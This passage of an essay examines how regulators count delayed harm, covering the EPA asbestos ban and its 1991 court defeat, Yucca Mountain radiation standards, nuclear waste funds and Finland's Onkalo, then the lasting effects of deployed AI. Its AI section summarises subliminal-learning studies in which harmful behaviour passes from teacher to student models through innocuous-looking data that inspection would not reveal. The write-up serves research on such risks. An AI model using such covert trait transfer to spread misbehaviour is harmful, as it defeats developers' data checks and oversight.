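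The White House gave way, and EPA proposed a single rule in January 1986. The agency then undercounted the rule's benefits. Staff in its toxic substances office objected in principle to putting a price on a life, so they reported deaths avoided without a dollar value. An early draft also left out the benefits of avoiding future removal and disposal, which EPA considered too "speculative", and so omitted much of the harm from asbestos that stays in buildings.

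### Thirteen years of exposure

EPA estimated that its final rule would prevent 202 cancer deaths at a cost of roughly $450 million to $800 million. The count covered 13 years and ended in 2000. EPA described any lives saved after that as "unquantified benefits".

EPA's 13-year cut-off applied only to asbestos exposure. Van Houtven and Cropper (1996), in *When is a Life Too Costly to Save?*, explain that the agency counted the cancers expected from those 13 years of exposure, whenever they appeared. They cite estimates that half of these cancers would occur between 2025 and 2054 and another 30% after that.

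EPA also calculated a version in which it discounted the deaths at 3%, but only from the year of exposure, which reduced the 202 to 148. A rough calculation shows how much further the number falls if the analyst uses the year of illness. Suppose a fifth of the cancers occur in 2015, half in 2040 and the remaining 30% in 2065, and the analyst discounts them to 1989:

| Method | Deaths avoided |
|---|---|
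| No discounting | 202 |
| 3%, from the year of exposure (EPA's version) | 148 |
| 3%, from the year of illness | about 48 |
| 10%, from the year of illness | about 4 |

At the budget office's rate, 202 deaths would have counted as four. Even at 3%, the choice of date matters more than whether to discount at all. Discounting would reduce the count less if the analyst also allowed the value of preventing a death to rise as people become richer.

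### The 1991 ruling

Manufacturers challenged the ban in the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which overturned it in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). Judge Jerry Smith's opinion relied mainly on EPA's failure to evaluate alternatives to a ban, rather than on its discounting. The Toxic Substances Control Act required the agency to choose the least burdensome measure that would reduce the risk enough, but EPA had compared a ban only with no further action. It considered five versions of the ban, which differed only in their dates, and never calculated how many deaths warning labels or stricter workplace rules would prevent. Smith also objected that EPA had ignored the dangers of substitutes and had introduced important exposure estimates after public comment had closed.

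The court agreed with the budget office that EPA must discount benefits if it discounts costs, but it did not adopt the office's rate. It found 3% reasonable because real interest rates had usually been between 2% and 4%. It also required EPA to discount from the time of injury. Smith imagined two workers exposed to asbestos in 1995, one inhaling a harmless trace and the other enough to cause disease quickly, and complained that EPA's method would treat them alike. These workers, however, differ mainly in whether they fall ill at all. A clearer example would compare a worker who falls ill after five years with one who falls ill after 40. EPA's method does treat those two alike, and Heinzerling later defended a similar approach, arguing that the benefit begins when the risk falls.

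The 13-year count troubled the court more. EPA argued that lives saved after 2000 would justify costs that otherwise looked far too high. Smith replied that a 20-year-old starting work at the time would remain at risk for more than 30 years after the count ended, so nobody knew the true benefits. He accepted that unquantified benefits could decide a close case, but said EPA could not use them as a "trump card" to justify any cost. The court left it to EPA to choose a longer period.

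Asbestos pipe was the court's most striking example. EPA expected the ban on pipe to save about three lives over 13 years at a cost of $128 million to $227 million, or $43 million to $76 million per life. Smith remarked in a footnote that toothpicks would kill more than a dozen Americans in the same period.

A longer count would not necessarily have justified the pipe ban, because EPA also stopped counting costs in 2000. If every later year cost as much and saved as many people as each of the first 13, the cost per life saved would stay the same. A longer count helps a ban if its yearly costs fall or its yearly benefits rise. Costs might well have fallen here, since EPA assumed that substitutes would become 1% cheaper each year, but the pipe ban would have needed a much larger change.

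The cost per life also varied enormously between products. Van Houtven and Cropper list EPA's estimates, which differ slightly from the court's figures because the agency produced several versions:

| Product | Cost of ban | Cancers avoided | Cost per cancer avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement drum brake linings | $14 million | 136 | $0.1 million |
| Replacement disc brake pads | $6 million | 23 | $0.2 million |
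| Roof coatings | $76 million | 1.9 | $40 million |
| Pipe | $179 million | 4.0 | $45 million |
| Shingles | $32 million | 0.4 | $77 million |

Replacement drum brakes accounted for about two-thirds of the expected benefit. But the court thought that cars designed for asbestos brakes might crash more often with substitutes, and it faulted EPA for not studying that risk.

### Was the court right?

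Most legal scholars have condemned the ruling, but Masur and Posner (2017) defend it in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Judicial Role*. They argue that the judges needed only logic and simple arithmetic to find serious mistakes. They calculate that the ban on pipe costs $29 million per death avoided, even with EPA's undiscounted estimate of 4.38 deaths avoided and its lowest cost estimate of $128 million. EPA valued preventing a death at $4.5 million in 1984 and $5.75 million in 1997. The rule as a whole costs only $2.27 million per death avoided. They conclude that EPA should have banned fewer products.

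Their argument about pipe does not depend on how one discounts deaths, a question they leave open. They also say a fuller count could have made the rule look better or worse, because EPA had left out costs and dangers as well as benefits.

Rothschild agrees that EPA should have counted more benefits, but thinks a proper count would have justified the ban. For the 1984 version, she starts with EPA's estimate of 2,279 deaths among workers and adds deaths among the general public and from other diseases, for a total of about 4,400. She values each death at $3.7 million, the average of the range EPA recommended at the time, and spreads the deaths over 30 years, starting 15 years after the rule. At a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are about $7.5 billion and the costs $5.8 billion.

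Rothschild argues that discounting did not block the ban, but her own figures suggest it mattered more than she claims. At 10%, the benefits are $1.4 billion and the costs $1.9 billion, so the same ban fails a cost-benefit test. Her result also depends on a fairly short latency. With the rough dates used above for the 1989 rule, and the same delays from 1984, the 4,400 deaths would be worth about $3.8 billion at 3%, less than the cost.

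She finds much larger benefits for the 1986 version, over $20 billion at 3% and nearly $4.5 billion at 10%, because she uses a National Academy of Sciences estimate of the risk to people in cities. The academy had warned against treating that estimate as definitive. Some of that risk presumably came from asbestos already in buildings, which a ban on new products would not remove.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Rothschild totals the costs and benefits of the whole ban, while Masur and Posner examine each product. Banning asbestos brakes could save enough lives to justify the total cost even if banning asbestos pipe was a waste of money. Rothschild is more persuasive on the court's handling of other evidence. She points out that the judges gave credence to industry claims about substitutes that EPA had examined and rejected. The judges also wrote that a ban could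 not stand if any other regulation would reduce the risk to an acceptable level, which seemed to require EPA to study every alternative.

### US regulation up to late 2026

EPA never reissued the ban. Rothschild blames demoralised staff and a lack of support from political appointees, some of whom thought companies were abandoning asbestos faster than EPA could write a rule. In 2016 Congress amended the law so that EPA considers costs only when choosing how to regulate a chemical, not when deciding whether it poses an unreasonable risk.

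In March 2024 the agency banned the remaining uses of chrysotile. Chemical industry groups challenged the rule as too strict, while a union and a group of public health organisations, doctors and firefighters challenged it as too weak. The Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges on 19 November 2026. In *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Kurt Engelhardt (2026) held that none of the challengers had standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake to bring the case.

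The ban therefore survives, but the judges did not consider whether EPA had justified it, and the decision gives no guidance on how many years of benefits to count. The decision also does not suggest that the court has become more lenient, since the court had overturned EPA's rule on the solvent methylene chloride in September 2026 (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review and Vacates Methylene Chloride*).

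The lawyer Jon Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, calls the 2024 rule the first asbestos ban under the act to survive an appeal. He adds that asbestos from earlier uses remains unregulated. The new ban does not cover it, but older federal rules cover asbestos in schools, workplaces and demolition. The hazard to someone renovating an old building is much the same as before the ruling.

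### Who paid

Because the diseases took so long to appear, many of the companies responsible could not pay for them in full. Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos producer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of the lawsuits it faced and expected. Its reorganisation became the model for a law that Congress passed in 1994. Under that law, a bankrupt company puts money and shares into a trust, a court redirects all present and future asbestos claims to the trust, and the company stays in business without them.

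The trust sets a value for each disease and pays claimants a percentage of it, so that money remains for people who have not yet fallen ill. The trustees must predict illnesses decades ahead to choose the percentage. The Manville trust began by paying claims in full, soon ran short, and in 1995 cut its payments to 10%, or $20,000 on a $200,000 claim. By 2011 the US Government Accountability Office had counted 60 asbestos trusts, with about $37 billion in total.

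These trusts resemble the fund assumed in some arguments for discounting, but companies created them only after the harm had occurred, too late for decades of compound interest to help pay for it.

Insurers also paid, because many old policies covered any injury that occurred while the policy was in force, even if the claim came 30 years later. Courts had to decide whether the injury occurred at exposure, at diagnosis or throughout the years between, a question of timing similar to the one EPA faced. Asbestos claims contributed to the near-collapse of the Lloyd's of London insurance market in the early 1990s.

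The public paid part of the cost through medical care and the removal of asbestos from schools and hospitals. Since 1979 the British government has also paid lump sums to some sufferers whose former employers no longer exist. Victims who could not find anyone to compensate them bore the loss themselves. A fixed expiry period for claims would have left more people uncompensated, since even the EU's 25-year period for latent injuries would end before many mesotheliomas appear.

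### What one case can prove

People study asbestos because so many died from it, so its history cannot show how likely another product, such as an AI system, is to cause similar delayed harm. Suppose 1,000 new materials come into use, and 10 of them kill people decades later. If historians write only about those 10, every material their readers learn about will have been deadly, although the true rate is 1%. To estimate the rate, researchers would need a list of materials drawn up before anyone knew the results, including suspected hazards that turned out to be harmless.

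Asbestos is a counterexample to the claims that a serious hazard will always become apparent within a few years and that a company that profits from a hazard will still be able to pay when the victims fall ill. It also shows that an official count can omit later harm even when nobody has decided that it matters less. EPA's staff had objected to discounting future cancers, yet the agency published an estimate that did not quantify the lives saved by preventing exposure after 2000.

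## Radioactive waste: safety limits for a million years, money for decades

EPA counted the benefits of its asbestos ban over 13 years of exposure, but its radiation limits for a proposed nuclear waste site in Nevada apply for a million years. The limits contain no discount rate, so a dose in the year 500,000 counts in full. By contrast, managers of the funds that pay for such sites must decide how much money today will cover costs that come due decades later.

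### Half-life and the late peak

Nobody can tell when a single radioactive atom will decay, but large numbers of them decay at a steady, well-measured rate. The half-life of a substance is the time in which half of its atoms decay. If the half-life is T years, the share left after t years is

share left = (1/2)^(t/T)

Spent reactor fuel contains substances with very different half-lives. Caesium-137, which causes much of the radiation in the first centuries, has a half-life of 30 years, so only about 0.1% of it remains after 300 years. Neptunium-237 has a half-life of about 2.1 million years, so 99.7% of it remains after 10,000 years and 72% after a million. These neptunium figures ignore the new neptunium that forms as other elements in the fuel decay. Iodine-129 lasts even longer, with a half-life of 17 million years according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit in *Nuclear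 Energy Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004).

The total radioactivity of buried fuel falls from the first day, but the danger can peak much later because people near a repository receive a dose only from what escapes. At first, sealed metal containers hold everything. Over thousands of years the containers corrode, and groundwater dissolves some of the waste and slowly carries it towards wells. By then the caesium has decayed, but nearly all the neptunium is still there. The National Research Council's *Technical Bases for Yucca Mountain Standards* (1995) put the possible peak in risk at tens to hundreds of thousands of years after disposal, or later.

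The peak dose depends partly on whether the containers fail together. If 10,000 containers fail within 1,000 years, ten start to leak each year on average, compared with one each century if the failures are spread over a million years. After 100,000 years in a container, 97% of the neptunium is left, but failures at widely different times can still reduce the largest dose that any generation receives.

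### From 10,000 years to a million

EPA's first general standard for deep disposal, from 1985, covered 10,000 years. One of its aims was to keep deaths worldwide from a repository below 1,000 over that period, and it counted every death equally. If 1,000 deaths were spread evenly, one person would die every ten years, and discounting the deaths at 2% a year would reduce the total to about five.

In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain, in Nevada, as the only site for the government to study. Five years later it told EPA to write a separate standard for the site, "based upon and consistent with" the advice of the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy's committee found no scientific basis for limiting the standard to 10,000 years. It recommended testing the repository at the time of greatest risk, and thought the local geology was stable enough to allow this for about a million years. It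 thought human activity was predictable only for decades or, at most, a few hundred years.

EPA kept the 10,000-year period anyway. Its 2001 rule limited the dose to 15 millirem a year for a hypothetical person living near the site with the habits of today's residents. The average American receives roughly 300 millirem a year from natural sources. The government also had to estimate the peak dose after 10,000 years, but the rule set no limit on it. EPA argued that such distant projections were too unreliable for a licensing decision and that many other countries used 10,000 years.

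Nevada and several environmental groups sued. An industry association, which gave the case its name, separately challenged the groundwater limits and lost. One of the environmental groups' members lived 18 miles from the mountain. The D.C. Circuit held that he could sue even though a leak might not reach his valley for thousands of years, because the plan to bury 70,000 tonnes of waste next to his community was enough harm. The judges then struck down the 10,000-year period because EPA had rejected the Academy's advice outright. They said the agency could have started from that advice and adjusted it for policy reasons. The judges were enforcing an instruction from Congress, which Congress could still change. They did not hold that people in the distant future have a right to equal protection.

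EPA proposed a new rule in 2005 and issued *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008) three years later. The limits changed as follows:

| Version | Up to 10,000 years | 10,000 to 1 million years |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 rule | 15 millirem a year | Estimate required, no limit |
| 2005 proposal | 15 millirem a year | 350 millirem a year, using the median |
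| 2008 rule | 15 millirem a year | 100 millirem a year, using the mean |

The change from median to mean can decide whether the repository passes, because engineers run a computer model of it many times with different assumptions. Suppose that 60 of 100 runs give a peak dose of 10 millirem and 40 give 1,000. The median of 10 would pass easily under the 2005 proposal, but the mean of 406 would fail. Most commenters opposed the proposal, and EPA tightened both the limit and the test.

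The final 2008 rule still allows people after year 10,000 a dose almost seven times as high as people before it. EPA said the reason was uncertainty and denied that later people matter less. In a simplified model of the site, the range of likely doses widened about a hundredfold between year 10,000 and the time of the peak dose. The agency also pointed out that the later limit, 100 millirem a year, is accepted for the public today, but that limit covers a person's exposure to all man-made sources except medical ones. The National Research Council found that countries typically allow only 10 to 30 millirem of it for high-level waste. The rule therefore lets one repository expose future people to as much radiation as people today may receive from all those sources combined. As a discount this is still tiny, since a steady yearly rate of 0.02% would reduce the weight of a dose by the same factor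 over 10,000 years.

EPA's million-year limit has never had a real test. The government applied for a licence in 2008, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission extended its licensing rules to a million years in 2009. The Obama administration then abandoned the project, and Congress stopped funding it. The United States still has about 95,000 tonnes of spent fuel with no permanent disposal site, according to Joule Post's *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026* (2026).

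### Doses without a discount rate, funds with one

A dose limit applies to each year separately. The regulator asks whether anyone in the year 300,000 would receive more than 100 millirem that year, regardless of the doses in other years. This calculation does not need a discount rate because it does not add up harm across years.

A cost-benefit analysis would add up the harm over time, and even a small discount rate would then determine the result, as it did for the Swiss landfill. At 1% a year, a death in year 500 counts 0.7% as much as a death today, so an analyst could hardly justify paying extra for a container that lasts longer than a few centuries.

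Regulators have therefore shown that an institution can refuse to discount harm, even over periods much longer than recorded history. This is easier for radioactive waste because the hazard follows known physics. Regulators know what is in the waste and where it will be, and the half-life of neptunium is well established. Their forecasts may still be wrong, because the corrosion estimates for Yucca Mountain extrapolate from laboratory tests to periods thousands of times as long, and EPA acknowledged that nobody can confirm the projected doses by measurement.

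In 2008 EPA found that only Switzerland had a numerical standard lasting up to a million years. Sweden required a quantitative assessment for the first 1,000 years and a looser one afterwards. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations most countries follow, suggested in 2007 that decision-makers could consider giving less weight to doses in the distant future because those doses are so uncertain.

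Waste disposal is funded under different rules. A 1982 US law required nuclear power companies to pay into a Nuclear Waste Fund in proportion to the electricity they generated, so that those who produced the waste would pay for its disposal. A fund like this earns interest for decades before most of the bills are due, so the required payment depends on the return its managers expect. That expected return serves as the discount rate.

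Switzerland's waste disposal fund shows how much the payment depends on the assumed return, even when the waste and the safety rules stay the same. Until the end of 2019, the Swiss government assumed that the fund would earn 2% a year above inflation, and since 2020 it has assumed 1.6%. To cover a bill of 1 billion francs due in 50 years, plant owners would need 372 million francs today at the old rate and 452 million at the new one, or 22% more. For a bill due in 100 years, the new rate raises the amount needed by 48%.

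Over longer periods the estimates can become useless. In 2013 the US Department of Energy reported that its fund might end with anything from a $2 trillion deficit to a $4.9 trillion surplus, depending on interest rates, costs and other assumptions. A federal court found the range too wide to justify the fee, and the department stopped collecting it in 2014.

Discounting is easier to defend for radioactive waste than for asbestos, because the money exists and the law reserves it for disposal. Legislators could require AI developers to pay into a similar fund, though they would first need to estimate the cost. Even a well-managed waste fund pays only for disposal. It does not compensate a family that drinks contaminated water in 200,000 years, so Parfit's objection to discounting uncompensated harm still applies.

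### Who is wronged by spending, and who by waste?

David Okrent, an engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, thought that strictly protecting the distant future could be unfair to people alive now (Okrent 1999, *On Intergenerational Equity and Its Clash with Intragenerational Equity*). Suppose an extra $1 billion spent on better containers would prevent one death in 200,000 years. At EPA's $12 million per death prevented, the same sum could save about 83 people today. Even without discounting, someone who counts all lives equally should prefer to save the 83.

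Okrent's best evidence is how US regulators treat other poisons. Mercury and cadmium never decay, yet regulators often let companies leave them in the ground under a cap, and normally require the owner of a closed hazardous waste landfill to look after it for only 30 years. In *Pigford, Shrader-Frechette & the NRC Report on Yucca Mountain* (1998), Okrent objected to this uneven concern for later generations. Regulators could remove this inconsistency either by relaxing the rules for nuclear waste or by tightening those for chemicals.

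The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette saw nuclear waste as unfair to later generations. In *Unsafe at any depth* (1994), she asked whether it is ethical to impose the waste on people who have not consented to the risk and benefit little from it. Later generations cannot consent, and they will not use the electricity. In *Ethical Theory Versus Unethical Practice*, she also argued that the ICRP and the International Atomic Energy Agency promise equal protection for all generations but support practices that discriminate against later ones.

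Okrent and Shrader-Frechette were partly answering different questions. Okrent compared total benefits, while Shrader-Frechette asked what one group may do to another without permission. A company may not poison a village even if it could use the money to save more people elsewhere. This is a good reason to have a dose limit as well as a cost-benefit analysis.

Each argument also has a gap. Okrent's argument depends on the money saved on containers going to people who need it, but nobody had promised to spend it that way. In the American system, the money came from the companies that produced the waste and ultimately from their customers, who had used the electricity. Charging them for disposal doesn't seem to wrong them, unless the safety standard is far stricter than necessary.

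But consent cannot help us choose what to do with existing waste, because later people have not agreed to any of the options. Leaving the fuel in surface stores also puts people at risk. In 2004 the D.C. Circuit noted that over 161 million Americans lived within 75 miles of a nuclear waste store. The lack of consent is a better argument against producing more waste and for strict limits on leaks from existing waste.

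### The linear no-threshold assumption

A dose limit protects people only if regulators understand what the dose does to them. Most regulators use the linear no-threshold assumption, under which the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose and no dose is entirely safe. EPA used 0.000575 fatal cancers per rem (1,000 millirem). At that rate, a year at 15 millirem carries a risk of fatal cancer of about 1 in 116,000, and a year at 100 millirem about 1 in 17,000.

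The assumption extends evidence from higher doses, especially from the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, to doses too small to study directly. About one American in five dies of cancer, so researchers could not detect an extra risk of 1 in 116,000 even in a very large group. David Richardson and colleagues reported in 2023 that among some 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States, deaths from solid cancers rose roughly in proportion to the dose. This supports the assumption at fairly low doses, but it does not prove that the proportion holds down to zero.

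In a May 2025 order, President Trump called the assumption flawed and directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider relying on it and to consider fixed limits instead. In 2021 the commission had rejected petitions to abandon the assumption. The order did not itself change the Yucca Mountain limits, which EPA set under a separate law.

For radioactive waste, this dispute may matter more than the discount rate. Suppose that 1,000 people receive 100 millirem each year for 40 years. Under the linear assumption, EPA's figure gives 2.3 expected deaths. If radiation causes cancer only above some higher dose, the number is zero at any discount rate. If low doses are twice as dangerous as regulators think, the number is 4.6. Raising the discount rate from 2% to 3% reduces the weight of a death 40 years away by only about a third.

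The National Research Council anticipated part of this problem in 1995. Because scientists had often revised their estimates of the harm per unit of dose, it recommended that EPA limit the risk to a person instead of the dose. Under a risk limit, if a rem later turned out to be half as harmful, the permitted dose would automatically double and the level of protection would stay the same. But Congress had asked for a dose limit, and EPA set one.

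### Onkalo in late 2026

Finland has come closest to putting such a repository into use. Its repository, Onkalo, is on the island of Olkiluoto, off the west coast. The operator, Posiva, plans to seal spent fuel in iron and copper canisters and place them in tunnels 400 to 450 metres down in the bedrock. The Finnish nuclear regulator and its outside experts had spent more than 250 person-years on the project since 2000 when the regulator judged in August 2026 that the facility met the safety requirements (Xinhua, *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository*, 2026).

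The government granted the operating licence on 22 October 2026, 22 years after construction began. eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026) gives the capacity as 6,500 tonnes of uranium. Posiva cannot put fuel underground until it completes its tests and the regulator approves them. EconoTimes' *Finland Grants First Operating License for Permanent Spent-Fuel Site* (2026) reported two days later that there was no opening date, while Joule Post expects disposal to begin in the first half of 2027.

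The licence runs to the end of 2070, although the design is meant to isolate the waste for at least 100,000 years. The regulator proposed that Posiva carry out a full safety review within ten years and update its long-term forecast once the system is working. These reviews may reveal a badly made canister or an unexpected crack in the rock while workers can still respond, but they cannot show what condition the copper will be in after 50,000 years.

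Posiva's owners, the power companies Teollisuuden Voima and Fortum, are responsible for the project's finances, according to Demokraatti's *Posivalle vihreää valoa* (2026). Finland also has a state fund for nuclear waste, but it doesn't have to guess future returns as Switzerland does, because Finnish law does not discount the costs that companies must cover. Fortum discounts the same costs in its own accounts, so they look smaller there.

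## What deployed AI systems show so far about lasting and delayed harm

Nobody can forecast the effects of chatbots the way physicists can forecast the decay of nuclear waste. Khazanah Research Institute's *AI Companionship I* dates the start of the generative AI boom to 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. The longest possible record of mass use is therefore four years, so no study can have observed 20 years of chatbots' effects on people.

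Even four years without observed harm would be weak evidence against slow harm. If a harm takes at least ten years to appear, the first four years look the same whether or not it will occur. If the delay varies a lot, a few cases should appear early. For example, if delays were spread evenly between 0 and 40 years, a tenth of the eventual cases among people who started using chatbots in late 2022 would have appeared by now, and a smaller share among those who started later. These early cases would reveal the harm only if someone connected them to chatbot use.

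Researchers can already study whether AI systems and their products persist, and whether people's skills or well-being are changing in ways that could matter later.

### Downloaded and hosted models

Most people use hosted models, which run on the developer's computers, so the developer can correct them, restrict them or switch them off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights (the numbers that training produces), so anyone can run it on their own machines. Mistral previewed Mistral Large 4, which has a trillion parameters, on 6 October 2026 and promised the weights by the end of the month. Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) reported their release on 29 October. If Mistral finds a dangerous flaw in 2030, it can publish a warning and a better version, but it cannot delete the copies people have already downloaded.

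Companies tend to retire hosted models quickly. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and removed it from ChatGPT at the end of April 2025, although software developers kept access for longer. A retired model does no further harm once nobody can query it, even if the company keeps its weights. Anthropic committed in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists.

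This turnover is a good reason to doubt that a chatbot released today will still be misleading people in 40 years. Many downloaded models probably fall out of use too, since users prefer newer ones. If the number of people running an open model halved every year, only about one in a thousand would be left after ten years and one in a million after 20. The real rate is hard to measure because most people who run a model privately never report it. Some models will probably stay in use longer, such as one that a criminal keeps because its safeguards are easy to remove, or one in a factory controller that nobody updates.

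### AI-written code and text

Retiring a model does not remove what people have made with it. Software and its faults can last for decades. In 1989 a human programmer introduced a security flaw into Bash, a program that runs on a large share of the world's servers, and nobody reported it until 2014. An AI coding assistant could introduce a similar flaw that remains long after the developer has retired the assistant.

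*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) looks for such faults in changes that five coding assistants, including GitHub Copilot and Claude, made to over 6,000 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The researchers ran automatic checking tools on the code immediately before and after each change, so they could attribute a new fault to a particular AI edit. They included only changes that the project's records credit to an AI tool, which leaves out code that programmers pasted from a chatbot without mentioning it. The checking tools also find only the kinds of fault that their makers anticipated.

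*Will It Survive?* (2026) is about how long code written by AI agents remains in open-source projects. Any study of this has to allow for code that is still there when the study ends. Suppose a team watches 1,000 lines for two years, and programmers delete half of them after an average of six months. That average covers only the deleted lines. The other 500 might last another week or another 30 years, so two years of data can't establish how long AI-written code lasts on average.

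AI-written text can also affect later models after the model that produced it is retired, because developers collect web pages as training data. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of small language models, each on text generated by the one before, and the output deteriorated into nonsense. The decline was much smaller when they kept some of the original human text in the training data, as developers presumably would.

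Developers also deliberately train models on AI output. In distillation, a "student" model learns from the answers or word probabilities of a "teacher" model. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu et al., 2026) describes distillation from other models as a standard step in post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. A model retired in 2027 may therefore already have influenced its successor.

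### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a student model can pick up a bad trait from a teacher model's output even after a developer has removed every apparent trace of it. They called the effect subliminal learning because the training data seem unrelated to the trait.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything except numbers and separators, and trained a student model on 10,000 of the remaining examples. They then asked the student about its favourite animal in 50 ways, 100 times each. One of the models, Qwen, mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and in up to 97.9% after training on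 numbers from a teacher that had been told it loved wolves.

However, the effect depended heavily on the system prompt, a standing instruction that tells the model, for example, which company made it:

| System prompt during training | System prompt during the test | Highest share of "wolf" answers |
|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% |
| "You are Qwen…" | None | 13.1% |
| "You are Qwen…" | "You are ChatGPT…" | 19.9% |
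| "You are ChatGPT…" | "You are ChatGPT…" | 97.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | "You are Qwen…" | 1.0% |

These are the best results from several training set-ups with LoRA adapters of different sizes, so a typical result is weaker. LoRA is a training method that uses less computing power by leaving the original weights unchanged and learning a small correction to them, called an adapter. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, an adapter of rank 8 has 64,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16 million. The wolf preference was strongest at medium ranks, and the animal preferences did not transfer at all when the researchers adjusted every weight. They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA.

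Looking only for the teacher's exact trait can miss part of the effect. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) tested five open models with 30 colours, 30 animals and 30 cities. Numbers from a teacher that preferred emerald, for instance, could increase a student's preference for green more than for emerald. In 678 of 900 cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. The teacher's trait still came first in about one in four cases, compared with the one in 30 expected by chance.

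Askin and colleagues obtained similar results with harmful behaviour instead of a harmless fondness for wolves. They trained teacher models to give bad answers in one narrow area, such as medical advice, then used them to train student models on harmless prompts, and the students became more likely to give harmful answers. This happened even when the student wrote all the training text itself and the teacher only scored each word, so inspecting the text would not have revealed the problem. Training on good answers from almost any one area, or with a well-behaved teacher, was enough to restore good behaviour.

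Both of these studies also used LoRA, so they do not answer the objection that the effect may vanish under full training. Cloud and colleagues got their most reliable results through OpenAI's training service, whose methods are secret. According to *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), traits pass mainly between models that share a base model, so a quirk could persist within one company's family of models more easily than it could spread to a competitor's.

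These experiments follow a trait from one teacher to one student. How long the trait would last depends on how much of it each later generation keeps. If each generation kept 80% and a new one arrived every year, 11% would remain after ten years and 1% after 20. A trait that every generation kept in full would last until somebody noticed it and trained it away. Nobody has a good estimate of this percentage for the models people use.

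### Doctors before and after AI

Harm can also build up as people lose skills. Doctors who rely on AI may become worse at working without it, and this may harm patients years later. The clearest evidence comes from a study of colonoscopies in Poland, which Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published in 2025.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, usually over many years. The adenoma detection rate is the percentage of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Four Polish centres introduced software that points out possible growths on the screen at the end of 2021. From then on, chance decided whether a patient's examination used the software. Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* reports that the 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers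 compared the three months before the introduction with the three months after:

| Type of examination | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The doctors' unaided detection rate for adenomas fell by 6 percentage points. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. If the whole fall was real, about 39 patients had adenomas that the doctors missed but would previously have found.

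A before-and-after comparison can show that something changed, but it is much weaker evidence about the cause. The doctors may have been busier that winter, or their patients may have been healthier. The decline remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex, but unmeasured differences could still explain it. Random assignment does not solve this problem, because it makes the examinations with and without AI comparable only after AI was introduced. A control group would help. If detection had also fallen by 4 points at similar hospitals without the software, AI would explain only about 2 of the 6 points.

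The choice of baseline also affects how useful the software seems. Examinations with AI did 2.9 points better than unaided ones in the same months, but 3.1 points worse than unaided ones before the software was introduced. Either gap on its own could easily be due to chance. In The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, the study's senior author, Yuichi Mori, suggests that earlier trials, which found that AI improves detection, may have compared it with doctors whose unaided skills AI had already weakened.

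NEJM Clinician's *The first study to directly link improvement in the adenoma detection rate* describes an earlier Polish study that followed 146,860 patients for a median of six years and linked better detection to fewer cancers and deaths. The detection rate is therefore a useful early indicator, since researchers can measure it within months instead of waiting for tumours. The three-month comparison does not show whether the decline continues, levels off or disappears once doctors practise without AI again. It also does not cover trainees, who might never acquire the skill.

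### AI companions and loneliness

In November 2026 Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital published an online survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness.

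A one-time survey like this can show how common something is if the sample is representative, but it cannot show what causes what, as Gallup's researchers themselves point out. Suppose 300 out of 1,000 young people are lonely and AI has no effect on loneliness. If half of the lonely ones and 26% of the others start using an AI companion, there will be 332 users, of whom 45% will be lonely, compared with 22% of non-users. Loneliness would then be twice as common among users in the survey, even though the companions had not caused any of it.

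Following the same people over time is better because researchers can see whether AI companionship or loneliness came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) reports the result under the headline claim that talking to a chatbot will "just make you lonelier".

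The headline is too confident for this type of study. Comparing people with their own earlier answers removes the effect of stable differences between them, such as shyness, but not of events that change both chatbot use and loneliness. Someone whose partner leaves in March may start talking to a chatbot in April and feel lonelier in June. The researchers also recorded major life events, which helps, but they can hardly have recorded everything relevant. To isolate the effect of companion chatbots, they would have to assign them at random, and few people would accept such an assignment for years.

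Still, the 12-month study could eventually detect delayed harm if the researchers keep contacting the same people. Gallup's survey could also serve as a baseline, but asking a new group of 15- to 22-year-olds in 2046 would not show what happened to those who answered in 2026.

### Why incident databases miss gradual harm

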